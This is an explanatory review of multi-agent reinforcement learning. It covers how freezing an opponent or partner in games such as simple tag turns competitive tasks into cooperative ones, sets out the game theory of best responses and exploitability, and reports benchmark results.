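# Frozen opponents and partners in multi-agent learning: turning competitive tasks into cooperative ones, and what the results say about robustness

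## Policies, opponents and partners in multi-agent learning

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The agents may work towards one goal, like robots that fetch goods in a warehouse, or against each other, like players of a board game. Researchers who compare learning algorithms for teams often start from a competitive game and fix the behaviour of one side. Only the other side learns, and because its members share one score, the task becomes cooperative. Researchers can also fix the behaviour of some members of a team and train a newcomer to play alongside them.

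### Simple tag

The small game simple tag is a convenient example because researchers use it as both a contest and a team task. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) released it in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, with a set of two-dimensional "particle worlds" in which discs move and bump into each other. Farama, a non-profit organisation, now maintains the game, and *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* contains the exact rules. Three predators chase one prey among two round obstacles. The prey is smaller than the predators, accelerates faster, and has a top speed of 1.3 compared with their 1.0. All four start at random places in a square that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis. The game lasts 25 steps, and at each step every player moves left, right, up or down, or does nothing.

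When a predator touches the prey, all three predators get +10, whichever of them made the touch, and the prey gets −10. If two predators touch it in the same step, each predator gets +20 and the prey loses 20. Contact that lasts for several steps pays out again at every step. The prey also pays a charge for straying: nothing until it is 0.9 from the centre along either axis, then a sum that climbs to 1 at the edge of the square and to at most 10 per step and axis far outside it. Without that charge the faster player could simply run away for ever. (The names vary in a confusing way. Farama's code has "adversaries" for the predators, while Lowe and colleagues use "adversary" for the prey.)

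The vocabulary of the field fits onto this game easily, and Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define most of it. An agent is a decision-maker, here one of the four players. At each step it receives an observation. For a predator this is a list of 16 numbers: its own velocity and position, the relative positions of the obstacles and the other players, and the prey's velocity. The prey gets only 14 numbers, because its list leaves out how fast the predators are moving. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. The reward is the number that the agent receives after each step, an episode is one complete game, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Usually later rewards count for less:

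return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Lowe and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a touch at the start adds 10 to a predator's return and a touch twenty steps later adds about 3.6. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a more or less random policy, plays thousands of episodes, and keeps adjusting the policy towards actions that brought higher returns. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and the adjustments are small changes to its parameters.

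Games are also classified by their rewards. A game is cooperative if all agents receive the same reward, competitive (zero-sum) if one side gains exactly what the other loses, and mixed (general-sum) otherwise. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) classifies simple tag as mixed because each predator has to cooperate with two players and compete with one. The rewards also don't sum to zero, since one touch gives the predators 30 points in total and the prey loses 10. Each predator's partners are the other two predators, which share its reward, and its opponent is the prey, whose reward conflicts with theirs.

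### When everyone learns at once

Suppose all four players start from scratch. The prey moves clumsily at first, and a predator that heads straight for it scores well, so the predators' policies shift towards doing that. Meanwhile, the prey's policy shifts towards whatever avoids a straight charge, such as a late sidestep or a turn behind an obstacle. Once charging scores poorly, the predators may switch to cutting off the prey's escape, which works until the prey learns to counter that too.

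In multi-agent learning, an agent's learning problem changes because other agents are learning too. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For one predator, the chance that a given move leads to a touch depends on what the other three players do next, and their policies change from one week of training to the next. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that agents can adapt to one another endlessly.

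A changing prey also causes a practical problem. Many algorithms store past steps in a memory, the replay buffer, and learn from each several times. If the prey has changed since then, the stored steps show how to catch it as it used to behave. Lowe and colleagues give this as a reason why ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the return to expect from each action, has trouble with several learners.

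Partners also cause non-stationarity. A predator that has learned to block the left side because a teammate always comes from the right will do worse when that teammate changes its behavior. Freezing the prey's policy therefore removes one source of non-stationarity, but each predator still has to adapt to teammates whose policies are changing.

### Three families of algorithms

The algorithms tested on such tasks differ mainly in how they deal with the other agents. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) sorts them into three families.

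- Independent learners treat everybody else as part of the environment. In IQL (independent Q-learning) each agent estimates the returns of its own actions, and in IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) each agent adjusts its policy directly, with a limit on how far one update can move it.
- Methods with centralised critics add a network, the critic, that estimates returns during training from information about all agents. The critic in MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) takes in everyone's observations and actions, and the one in MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) judges the overall state of the game.
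- Value decomposition learns one estimate for the whole team and builds it out of individual estimates. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds these up, and QMIX blends them through a further network, under the condition that the team's best joint action is still each agent's own best action.

Agents from all three families act on their own observations once training is over.

Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG to address non-stationarity. If the critic is given every player's actions, the next state of the game follows from those actions, whatever policies produced them. The prey's later moves still depend on its policy, though, so the returns the critic estimates keep shifting as the prey learns.

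MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, so it can train predators and prey together despite their opposed rewards. VDN and QMIX cannot do this because they assume a single team reward. Lee and colleagues, for instance, tested QMIX on cooperative games but left it out of their experiments on simple tag. Training the predators with QMIX requires handling the prey separately, for example by freezing its policy.

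### Strong predators or a weak prey?

Even when an algorithm can train all four players, its results are hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues trained all four in simple tag, with five runs per algorithm, and plotted the rewards of predators and prey during training. With MAPPO, they saw a "constant tug-of-war" in which the predators' score rose as they learned to work together, then fell as the prey learned to dodge, and the cycle repeated. With DQN, a deep version of Q-learning that they ran separately for each agent, the predators scored low and the prey did well.

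They conclude that the MAPPO predators had learned to cooperate and the DQN predators had not. That may well be right, but the curves alone can't establish it, because each group of predators had only chased a prey trained with the same algorithm. A high predator score could come from good predators or from a prey that never learned to dodge properly. A flat curve is also hard to interpret, since both sides may be improving at the same rate. Albrecht and colleagues show such a case in a zero-sum game, where the learning curves look uninformative even though each agent would beat an untrained one.

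One remedy is to mix the pairings, as Lowe and colleagues did in a predator-prey game. They trained predators and prey with MADDPG and with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, and had each kind of predator chase each kind of prey. They used two versions of the game, both with three obstacles. The prey was 30% faster than the predators in one version and twice as fast in the other.

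| Predators | Prey | Touches per episode, prey 30% faster | Touches per episode, prey 100% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 11.0 | 0.202 |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 10.3 | 0.298 |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 16.1 | 0.405 |
| DDPG | DDPG | 9.4 | 0.321 |

In the slower version, MADDPG produces the better predators whichever prey they chase, but the size of their advantage depends almost entirely on the prey. It is 0.7 touches against the MADDPG prey and 6.7 against the DDPG prey. In the faster version, the order changes with the prey, and the DDPG predators do better against the MADDPG prey but worse against the DDPG prey. These averages come from three training runs each, and touches are very rare in the faster version, so the reversal is only weak evidence. Still, we can't say here which algorithm trains better predators without specifying the prey.

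*Multi-agent Actor-Critic with Time Dynamical Opponent Model* (2022) uses the same kind of test, known as cross-play, to rank three algorithms in a predator-prey game. Cross-play gives more information than a training curve, but testing a new algorithm requires access to the trained players of all its rivals, and the algorithm's average result depends on which rivals are included.

### Freezing the prey

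A simpler approach is to convert the competitive task into a cooperative one. Researchers first train predators and prey together for a while. They then freeze the prey's network, discard the predators, and train new ones against the frozen prey.

Walden, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning*, did this in simple tag. They trained all players with MADDPG, then froze the prey network and trained only predators in every later experiment. They compared plain MADDPG with two modifications of their own, one that lets agents infer what the others have just done and one that favours recent memories in the replay buffer. Both modifications outperformed plain MADDPG. All the predators faced the same prey, so a difference in its skill cannot explain the gap, but chance could, because they ran each method only once.

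The conversion does nothing to the predators' rewards, because the three already receive the same reward for every touch. What disappears is a learner with an opposed interest. The prey's −10 no longer has any effect, since no policy is left for it to adjust. The learning agents now all have one reward, which makes the task fully cooperative, and VDN and QMIX can run on it. (The formal model of such a task is a Dec-POMDP, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process.)

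Albrecht and colleagues recommend measuring learning curves in zero-sum games against a fixed opponent, either trained beforehand or written by hand. They note that if this opponent is far better than the learners, the curve won't show the learners' progress until they come close to its level.

### Frozen, non-reactive, weak

A frozen policy is a rule that no longer changes, but an agent following it can still react to what happens around it. Walden and colleagues' frozen prey still takes in its 14 numbers at every step and moves accordingly; they describe it as dodging and weaving between the predators at high speed. A fixed policy can also be written by hand rather than trained. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) includes hand-written "Chaser" predators, which never learn but respond to every turn the prey makes by accelerating as hard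 as they can towards its current position.

A non-reactive player's actions do not depend on what the others do. A prey that circles an obstacle along a set path is non-reactive, as is one that moves at random. Predators could learn to wait on the circling prey's path, but this would not work against a prey that reacts when it sees them waiting.

A weak prey is one that predators catch often, either because it had little training or because of its body. Farama's current *Simple Tag* documentation describes an optional curriculum in which the prey moves at 50% of its normal speed, then 75%, then full speed. In the first two stages it is slower than the predators. Such a prey can be weak while it is still learning, and a frozen prey can be strong. Strength also depends on which predators are chasing. In the slower version of Lowe and colleagues' game, MADDPG predators caught the DDPG prey more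 often than the MADDPG prey, while DDPG predators caught it slightly less often.

A frozen prey cannot learn from one episode to the next. If the predators discover that it always breaks left when two of them close in from the right, the trick will keep working, and training will reward them for relying on it. A learning prey would eventually stop breaking left. Lowe and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that agents in competitive settings can arrive at a strong policy by overfitting to their competitors, and that such policies are brittle and may fail when the competitors change strategy, which a frozen competitor never does. The same worry applies to partners, since a new agent that trains with one frozen teammate may learn that teammate's habits and little about teamwork in general.

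Papoudakis and colleagues tested nine algorithms on a converted version of simple tag, against a prey trained with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes. QMIX reached a return of about 31, IQL about 22 and MADDPG 12.5. All nine algorithms faced the same prey, so the comparison is fair, unlike that between the curves of Lee and colleagues. It is unclear whether QMIX's return reflects skill at hunting together or knowledge of one prey's habits, and what it predicts about performance with a prey or partner the team has not met.

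## Theory: what freezing a player does to the problem

Freezing the prey in simple tag changes the mathematical problem the predators have to solve. A short calculation shows what the new problem is and how a team can score well against one frozen player and get nothing against another.

### From a game to a team task

The general model for agents with separate observations is the partially observable stochastic game. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, define it by these parts:

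- a set of agents, each with its own actions and observations;
- a set of states, where a state describes the whole situation at one step, with a probability for each possible starting state;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for every combination of actions;
- an observation rule, which gives the probability of what the agents observe;
- a reward function for each agent;
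- a horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all agents have the same reward function.

In simple tag, a state consists of the positions and velocities of the players and the positions of the obstacles. Write a for the joint action of the three predators, b for the action of the prey, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that these actions lead from state s to state s′. A frozen prey has a fixed policy m, where m(b | s) is the probability that it chooses b in state s. (The prey gets only 14 numbers, but they follow from the state.) Averaging over the prey's possible actions gives a new transition rule and a new reward:

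Pₘ(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of m(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

Rₘ(s, a) = sum over b of m(b | s) × R(s, a, b)

*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) derives both formulas for a single learner among fixed opponents. The formulas also hold when *a* is the joint action of a team.

Freezing the prey makes its choice a chance event with fixed odds for the predators. Suppose a cornered prey breaks left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The predators' joint action leads to a touch with probability 0.9 if the prey breaks left and 0.2 if it breaks right. The chance of a touch is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The reward for a touch is 10, so the induced reward is 6.9.

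The remaining problem is a Dec-POMDP, with a set of states, three agents that each have their own actions and observations, a transition rule that stays the same throughout training, and one reward function for all three. In *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game*, Leroy, Pisane and Ernst (2022) also note that in any game between two teams, if one team's policy stays fixed, the other team faces a Dec-POMDP.

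Non-stationarity appears in the formulas as a change in m. If the prey is still learning and starts to break left only 40% of the time, the same joint action leads to a touch with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. Because Pₘ depends on m, two research groups that freeze different preys give their predators different tasks, even if they run identical game code.

### Opponents with memory

The expression m(b | s) assumes that the prey decides from the current state alone. A prey that alternates between left and right breaks this assumption, because the state doesn't record its last move, so the prey can act differently in the same state. Adding the missing information, here the last move, to the state fixes this.

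Zhu and Lin study frozen opponents that remember the last K steps. Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, copies the other player's last move, so it has a memory of one step. Against such opponents, the learner faces an ordinary decision problem in which a state consists of the current situation plus the last K steps of play. Zhu and Lin prove that the learner needs no more memory than its opponents, because some best policy depends on at most the last K steps. If the opponents' memories differ in length, K is the longest.

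Frozen neural networks can have memory too. Many agents use recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from one step to the next, and the state has to include that summary. Sometimes adding this memory is not enough. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) studies agents that run on small controllers with a limited number of internal settings. It shows that adding only the other agents' current settings to the state does not produce a proper model for the remaining learner. The learner's observations can depend on what the others have just done and seen, which their settings may not record.

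Oliehoek and colleagues avoid the difficulty by adding the other agents' entire history of actions and observations to the state. This works for any policy, and they note that the policy may even be a learning algorithm such as Q-learning. A prey that learns during an episode and starts afresh in the next is mathematically a fixed policy that depends on its history within the episode. The conversion fails when the prey carries what it has learned into the next episode, because its behaviour then depends on information that no state within a single episode contains.

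### Freezing the only partner

In a two-player cooperative game, freezing one partner leaves a single learner, so the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP, the standard model of one agent that cannot see the full state. In simple tag with a frozen prey, researchers would also have to freeze two of the three predators to leave only one learner.

The remaining learner can still face a hard problem. Everything its partner has seen and done is now a hidden part of the state, which the learner must estimate from its own observations. Oliehoek and colleagues compare this to carrying a table with someone while reasoning about the inner workings of that person's brain and every image that reaches their eyes. They conclude that the exact calculation is infeasible in general, and spend the rest of their paper looking for smaller models that leave out whatever does not affect the learner.

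### The goal becomes a best response

In a game with conflicting rewards, no joint policy is best for everyone, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Freezing the opponent simplifies the problem to maximizing a single score.

A policy that does so is a best response. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines it for agent i as

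BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = the set of policies πᵢ that maximise Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all other agents and Uᵢ for agent i's expected return. It is a set because several policies may tie. In a converted task the whole team takes the place of agent i, and the frozen opponent the place of π₋ᵢ. Predators trained against a frozen prey are therefore looking for a best response to that prey. The definition does not mention any other prey.

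Freezing also removes the need to be unpredictable. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon and finite sets of actions and observations has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic, meaning that each agent always does the same thing after the same observations. A team that randomises is choosing at random among deterministic joint policies, so its expected score is a weighted average of theirs and cannot exceed the best of them. Learning algorithms do randomise during training to explore, but once a team has found an optimal deterministic policy, randomising cannot improve its expected score against a frozen prey, though it might help a lot against one that adapts.

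### Why the task stays hard

Freezing the opponent does not make the team's problem easy, because the teammates still have to coordinate without seeing what the others see. For example, the decentralised tiger problem, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis use as a test, has no opponent who makes choices. Two agents stand before two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. Neither knows what the other has heard or done. The penalty for opening the wrong door is smaller if both agents open it together, and the reward for opening the right door is larger, so each agent has to guess what its partner believes.

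The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. A deterministic policy specifies one of three actions for every sequence of sounds an agent might have heard. Over h steps there are 2^h − 1 such sequences, so each agent has 3^(2^h − 1) policies. The two agents together have 729 joint policies over two steps, about 4.8 million over three, and about 206 trillion over four. An episode of simple tag lasts 25 steps, and its agents choose among five actions and have far more than two possible observations.

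A general shortcut around the crudest method, checking every plan, is unlikely. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares the worst-case difficulty of three problems with a horizon shorter than the number of states. With one agent that sees the full state, the problem is P-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. With one agent that sees part of the state, it is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time. With two or more agents that have separate observations, it is NEXP-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for this third problem, and solving its worst cases probably takes doubly exponential time.

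Their proof starts from a puzzle in which someone has to cover a huge grid with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the corresponding team task, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both have the same complete, correct tiling in mind beforehand. The task is hard even without an opponent because each agent has to act on its own information in a way that fits the other's actions.

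These are worst-case results, and some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete if the agents' combined observations reveal the full state and no agent affects another's movements or observations. Simple tag does not meet these conditions because the predators bump into each other, and when the prey reacts to one predator, its position changes for the other two as well. Learning algorithms still often find good policies in such tasks, but without a guarantee that these policies are best responses, even to the one prey used in training.

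### Two guards and two exits

A small example shows how well a best response scores when the opponent changes. Two guards catch a prey only if both stand at the exit it takes. There are two exits, left and right, and all three players choose at the same time. A catch scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Suppose the frozen prey goes left with probability 0.7. The guards score 0.7 on average if both go left, 0.3 if both go right, and 0 if they split up. "Both left" is the best response, and a good learning algorithm will find it. But any prey that learns what these guards do will always go right, and the guards will then score 0.

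The guards can protect themselves by randomising. If one goes left with probability x and the other independently goes left with probability y, a prey that goes left is caught with probability xy, and one that goes right is caught with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). Since x(1 − x) and y(1 − y) are each at most 1/4, the product of the two catch probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. The guards reach that limit by each tossing a fair coin, which gives them a 1/4 chance of catching the prey whatever it does.

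The guards do better if they share one coin and both go left on heads and right on tails, which scores 0.5 against every prey. No policy can guarantee more, because if the prey tosses its own coin, even perfectly coordinated guards are at the wrong exit half the time.

Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, works through the same game with three pennies instead of guards and exits. He describes the shared coin as a set of envelopes. Before the game, the team writes several complete plans, each specifying what every member will do, and draws one envelope at random. The members don't have to talk just before the game if they can all read a common signal, such as a clock, and use it to pick the same envelope. The signal has to be secret, because a prey that can read the same clock and knows the rule will go to the other exit.

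For teams without such a signal, *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which each member randomises independently, using probabilities that make the team's worst-case score as high as possible. For the guards, this means each flips a fair coin, which gives a value of 0.25. As *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) explains, this value is unique, and no Nash equilibrium of the game is better for the team. Some are much worse. For example, both guards going left and the prey going right is a Nash equilibrium with a score of 0, because the prey is already safe and a single guard who switches exits still catches nothing.

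Because the guards have no shared coin and must randomise independently, the value of the game depends on which side announces its randomised policy first, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game. If the guards announce their probabilities first, they can secure only 0.25. If the prey announces first, its best choice is a fair coin, and the guards score 0.5 by both going to the same exit.

The gap can grow with the size of the team. Three guards who all have to be at the right exit can guarantee only 0.125 with separate coins, but 0.5 with a shared one. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (2023) cites a general formula for how large the gap can get, and both examples match it exactly. The question matters in practice for security. In *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), Basilico, Celli and colleagues have in mind a defender who controls several resources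 that cannot communicate with each other.

Predators trained by the usual algorithms are in a similar position, since each acts on its own observations after training. In the guards' game, this doesn't put them at a disadvantage against a frozen prey, because "both left" requires no randomising. Training against that prey therefore gives them no reason to learn to randomise, either separately or together.

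### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a policy's worst-case score falls below the best score any policy can guarantee. If the guards may share a coin, the best guarantee is 0.5. "Both left" has a worst case of 0, so its exploitability is 0.5. Flipping separate coins has an exploitability of 0.25, and sharing one has an exploitability of 0.

Exploitability depends on what the team is allowed to do. If the guards can't share a coin, the best guarantee is 0.25, so the exploitability of "both left" drops to 0.25 and that of separate coins drops to 0, even though the guards behave as before. In games as large as simple tag, nobody can compute the best guarantee or the worst case by hand, so researchers have to estimate the worst case, for instance by training an opponent against the finished team.

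### A pool of two preys

An obvious improvement is to train against several frozen opponents. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the usual objective, which is to maximise the average return over a set of fixed policies, each equally likely and unchanged during an episode. Suppose the guards now face two prey, one that goes left with probability 0.7 and one that goes left with probability 0.3.

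| Guards' policy | Prey that goes left 70% of the time | Prey that goes left 30% of the time | Average over the pool | Worst case over all preys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both right | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A separate coin each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One shared coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Both left" now averages 0.5, the highest average any policy can reach in a single round. The shared coin also averages 0.5, so the pool average doesn't distinguish the two policies, even though the shared coin guarantees 0.5 and "both left" guarantees nothing. Separate coins have the lowest average, although they do guarantee something. Reporting the lowest score in the pool instead of the average would help a little, but that score is 0.3 for "both left", whose true worst case is 0.

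A pool does give the team a reason to identify its opponent. Suppose the guards meet the same prey on two nights and see which exit it takes on the first. If it goes left, the chance that it is the prey that prefers left rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance that it goes left again is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Guards who both go to the exit the prey used last time therefore average 0.58 on the second night, while guards who ignore the first night can't average more than 0.5. This gain in adaptability is real but limited to the pool, since a prey that always switches exits would escape these guards every time on the second night.

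Formally, the opponent's identity becomes another hidden part of the state and stays constant through the episode. The team still faces a Dec-POMDP, but a harder one. Zhu and Lin show that even for a single learner, the best response to a pool of opponents may need unlimited memory and is intractable to compute in general.

The reduction also holds when the pool grows during training. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) train a team of pursuing drones against frozen past versions of an evading drone, and vice versa. They point out that each episode is then a cooperative problem that ordinary multi-agent algorithms can handle. But the mixture of opponents shifts between episodes as new versions join the pool, so some non-stationarity returns.

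### Two robots and two doors

With partners, the problem is that the best response to one may fail with another. Suppose two robots that cannot communicate each choose the left or right door, and they score 1 if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. If the first robot is frozen and always goes left, the second robot's best response is to go left, and the pair scores 1. If the second robot is then paired with a new partner that has learned to go right, they score 0.

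"Both left" and "both right" are both optimal, so a successful training run can end with either. If half of all runs end with left and half with right, robots from separate runs will match only half the time, even though each scores 1 with its training partner.

Both pairs of robots are in a Nash equilibrium, but this gives them no protection. An equilibrium does protect a player in a two-player zero-sum game, where the opponent's equilibrium policy is a best response. Since the opponent gains whatever the player loses, that policy also makes the player's score as low as possible, so the player scores at least as much against any other opponent. The guards with the shared coin, who count as one player, have such a guarantee of 0.5.

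In the doors game, the partner's equilibrium policy is also a best response, but the partner has the same interests as the robot. Its policy makes the shared score as high as possible, so the robot would score the same or less with any other partner. In the zero-sum equilibrium, by contrast, the player already faces the worst possible opponent.

If the robot tossed a coin, it would score 0.5 on average with any partner, half of what a pair with a shared convention would get. Two robots that both toss coins are also in equilibrium. To do better with a new partner, the robot needs to work out which convention that partner follows, and training with a single frozen partner gives it no practice at that.

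The zero-sum guarantee holds only for policies that are in equilibrium, which large neural networks at best approximate. It also does not strictly apply to simple tag, because the prey is penalized for straying out of bounds, so its best policy may not be the worst one for the predators.

### Games without a ranking

Researchers often use a frozen opponent to decide which of several players is best. This assumes that the players have an order of strength, but in a non-transitive game they have none. For example, A may always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

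Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and each player draws against its own copy. If B is the frozen test opponent, the ranking is A, B, C. With C as the test opponent it is B, C, A, and with A it is C, A, B. Each test produces a clear winner and a clear loser, and playing more games would only make the result look more certain. Training has the same weakness, because a learner that trains against a frozen C may well learn B's strategy, beat C every time, and still lose to A.

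Testing against all three exposes the problem if researchers look at the individual results, but a single number per player can hide it again. Leroy and colleagues, for example, rate their teams with Elo, the chess rating system, which turns differences in rating into predicted chances of winning. If A, B and C played each other equally often, Elo would rate them the same and predict an even contest in every match, although every match has a certain winner.

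The guards' game contains a cycle of this kind. "Both left" is the guards' best response to a prey that goes left, but the prey then does best to switch to the right, the guards do best to follow, and the cycle repeats. The tug-of-war that Lee and colleagues saw in simple tag may have been partly such a cycle. These cycles matter more in some games than in others. Where one player is better than another against nearly everybody, a frozen opponent of suitable strength will rank the two correctly.

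### The exogenous Dec-POMDP

The theory so far treats each frozen opponent as a separate task. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the exogenous Dec-POMDP to describe a family of these tasks. An index y, called the regime, specifies the opponent's policy and other conditions, such as the starting distance between the teams. Something outside the team's control selects y for each episode. All regimes share the same states, actions, observations and discount factor, but the transition rule, reward function and starting positions may differ.

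Their transition rule averages over the opponent's response u in regime y:

Pʸ(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a, u) P_Y(du | s, y)

This is the formula for Pₘ with an integral in place of the sum and P_Y in place of the frozen policy m. The team trains to maximise its average return over one set of regimes, and researchers then test it on another set that may include regimes it did not train on.

What the formalism adds is a division of the state into two parts. One part, Sᵈ, responds directly to the team's current action. The other, Sʳ, does not, because the opponent or the environment updates it. In simple tag the predators' own positions would belong to Sᵈ and the prey's position to Sʳ. To make this precise, Kim and colleagues use conditional mutual information, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when certain things are already known. Two quantities have to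 be close to zero at every step t:

I(Sʳₜ₊₁ ; Aₜ | Sₜ, Yₜ) and I(Sᵈₜ₊₁ ; Yₜ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Here A is the team's action and Y is the opponent's response. The team's action should add almost no information about the next Sʳ once the current state and the opponent's response are known. Likewise, the opponent's response should add almost no information about the next Sᵈ once the current state and the team's action are known. These conditions hold only approximately in practice, since players who collide affect each other's positions within a single step.

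The word "exogenous" is a little misleading here, because the opponent reacts to the team and only the choice of regime is independent of the team. When a predator moves left, its own position changes immediately, and the frozen prey responds to the new position one step later. Kim and colleagues build a learning algorithm on this delayed influence and test it mainly on a StarCraft-like game with opponent strategies that were not part of training.

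The definition excludes opponents that learn at the same time as the team, along with any mutual adaptation towards an equilibrium. It also excludes an adversary that studies the finished team and then chooses the frozen policy that hurts it most. That opponent is fixed during play, but the regime is no longer independent of the team. In the guards' game, guards who always go left can expect 0.5 if the prey is drawn at random from the two in the pool, but 0 if the prey chooses its policy after watching them.

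## Published practice: how benchmarks replace the opponent, and why

Researchers who convert a competitive game into a cooperative one need a policy for the side that will not learn. Some train one and freeze it, while others write one by hand or let the opponent move at random. If the game comes with a computer player, they can use that. Their choice affects what the team has to learn and sometimes whether its members have to cooperate.

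### The EPyMARL benchmark

Papoudakis and colleagues give one of the fullest accounts of converting competitive tasks into cooperative ones. They compared nine algorithms on 25 cooperative tasks and released the code as a library, EPyMARL. Two of the tasks, simple tag ("Tag" in their results) and Adversary, were originally competitive. The five StarCraft tasks needed no conversion because StarCraft has a scripted enemy.

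In Adversary, two team members and one adversary move around two landmarks, one of which is the goal. Only the team members know which one, but the adversary can see where everybody is. At each step, the team's reward is the adversary's distance from the goal minus the nearest team member's distance from it. If the adversary is 0.8 away and the nearest team member is 0.1 away, the reward is 0.7. If the team heads straight for the goal, the adversary can infer which landmark it is, so the team does better to cover both.

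In both games the group trained all players with MADDPG for 25,000 episodes, froze the prey or the adversary, and then trained new teams against it with each of the nine algorithms. The frozen network controls its player through a "wrapper", software that sits between the game and the learning algorithm. An older version of the EPyMARL library's instructions, *Extended Python MARL framework*, contains the command that switches the wrapper on. The library includes the trained prey and adversary, so anyone can train a team against the same opponents.

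According to the same instructions, the library adds up the agents' separate rewards and gives each agent the sum. Without the wrapper, a touch in simple tag would therefore earn all four players +20, including the prey, and the prey would learn to get caught.

The new teams' training time depended on the type of algorithm. The off-policy algorithms (IQL, VDN, QMIX and MADDPG), which reuse old steps from a replay buffer, trained for 2 million steps. The on-policy algorithms (IPPO, MAPPO, IA2C, MAA2C and COMA), which learn only from fresh play, trained for 20 million. IA2C and MAA2C are simpler relatives of IPPO and MAPPO that make only one update from each batch of play. COMA credits an agent by comparing its action with what the team could expect from that agent's usual behaviour.

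Papoudakis and colleagues ran every algorithm with five random seeds and tested the teams for 100 episodes at each of 41 points during training. For the "maximum return", they averaged the five runs at each point and took the highest of these averages. They also reported the average over all 41 points. The figures below are for teams whose members share one network, except in the last column, where each member has its own. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

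| Algorithm | Training steps | Adversary, maximum | Tag, maximum | Tag, average over training | Tag, maximum with separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 2 million | 9.67 ± 0.66 | 31.18 ± 3.81 | 15.00 | 26.88 ± 5.61 |
| VDN | 2 million | 9.28 ± 0.90 | 24.50 ± 2.19 | 15.24 | 18.44 ± 2.51 |
| IQL | 2 million | 9.38 ± 0.91 | 22.18 ± 2.83 | 13.70 | 19.18 ± 2.30 |
| MAA2C | 20 million | 12.06 ± 0.45 | 19.95 ± 7.15 | 11.93 | 26.50 ± 1.42 |
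| IPPO | 20 million | 12.17 ± 0.32 | 19.44 ± 2.94 | 13.60 | 18.46 ± 5.19 |
| MAPPO | 20 million | 11.30 ± 0.38 | 18.52 ± 5.64 | 13.78 | 17.96 ± 8.82 |
| IA2C | 20 million | 12.12 ± 0.44 | 17.44 ± 1.31 | 12.43 | 16.04 ± 8.08 |
| MADDPG | 2 million | 8.97 ± 0.89 | 12.50 ± 6.30 | 6.65 | 2.82 ± 3.56 |
| COMA | 20 million | 8.05 ± 0.89 | 8.72 ± 4.42 | 5.11 | 19.14 ± 7.50 |

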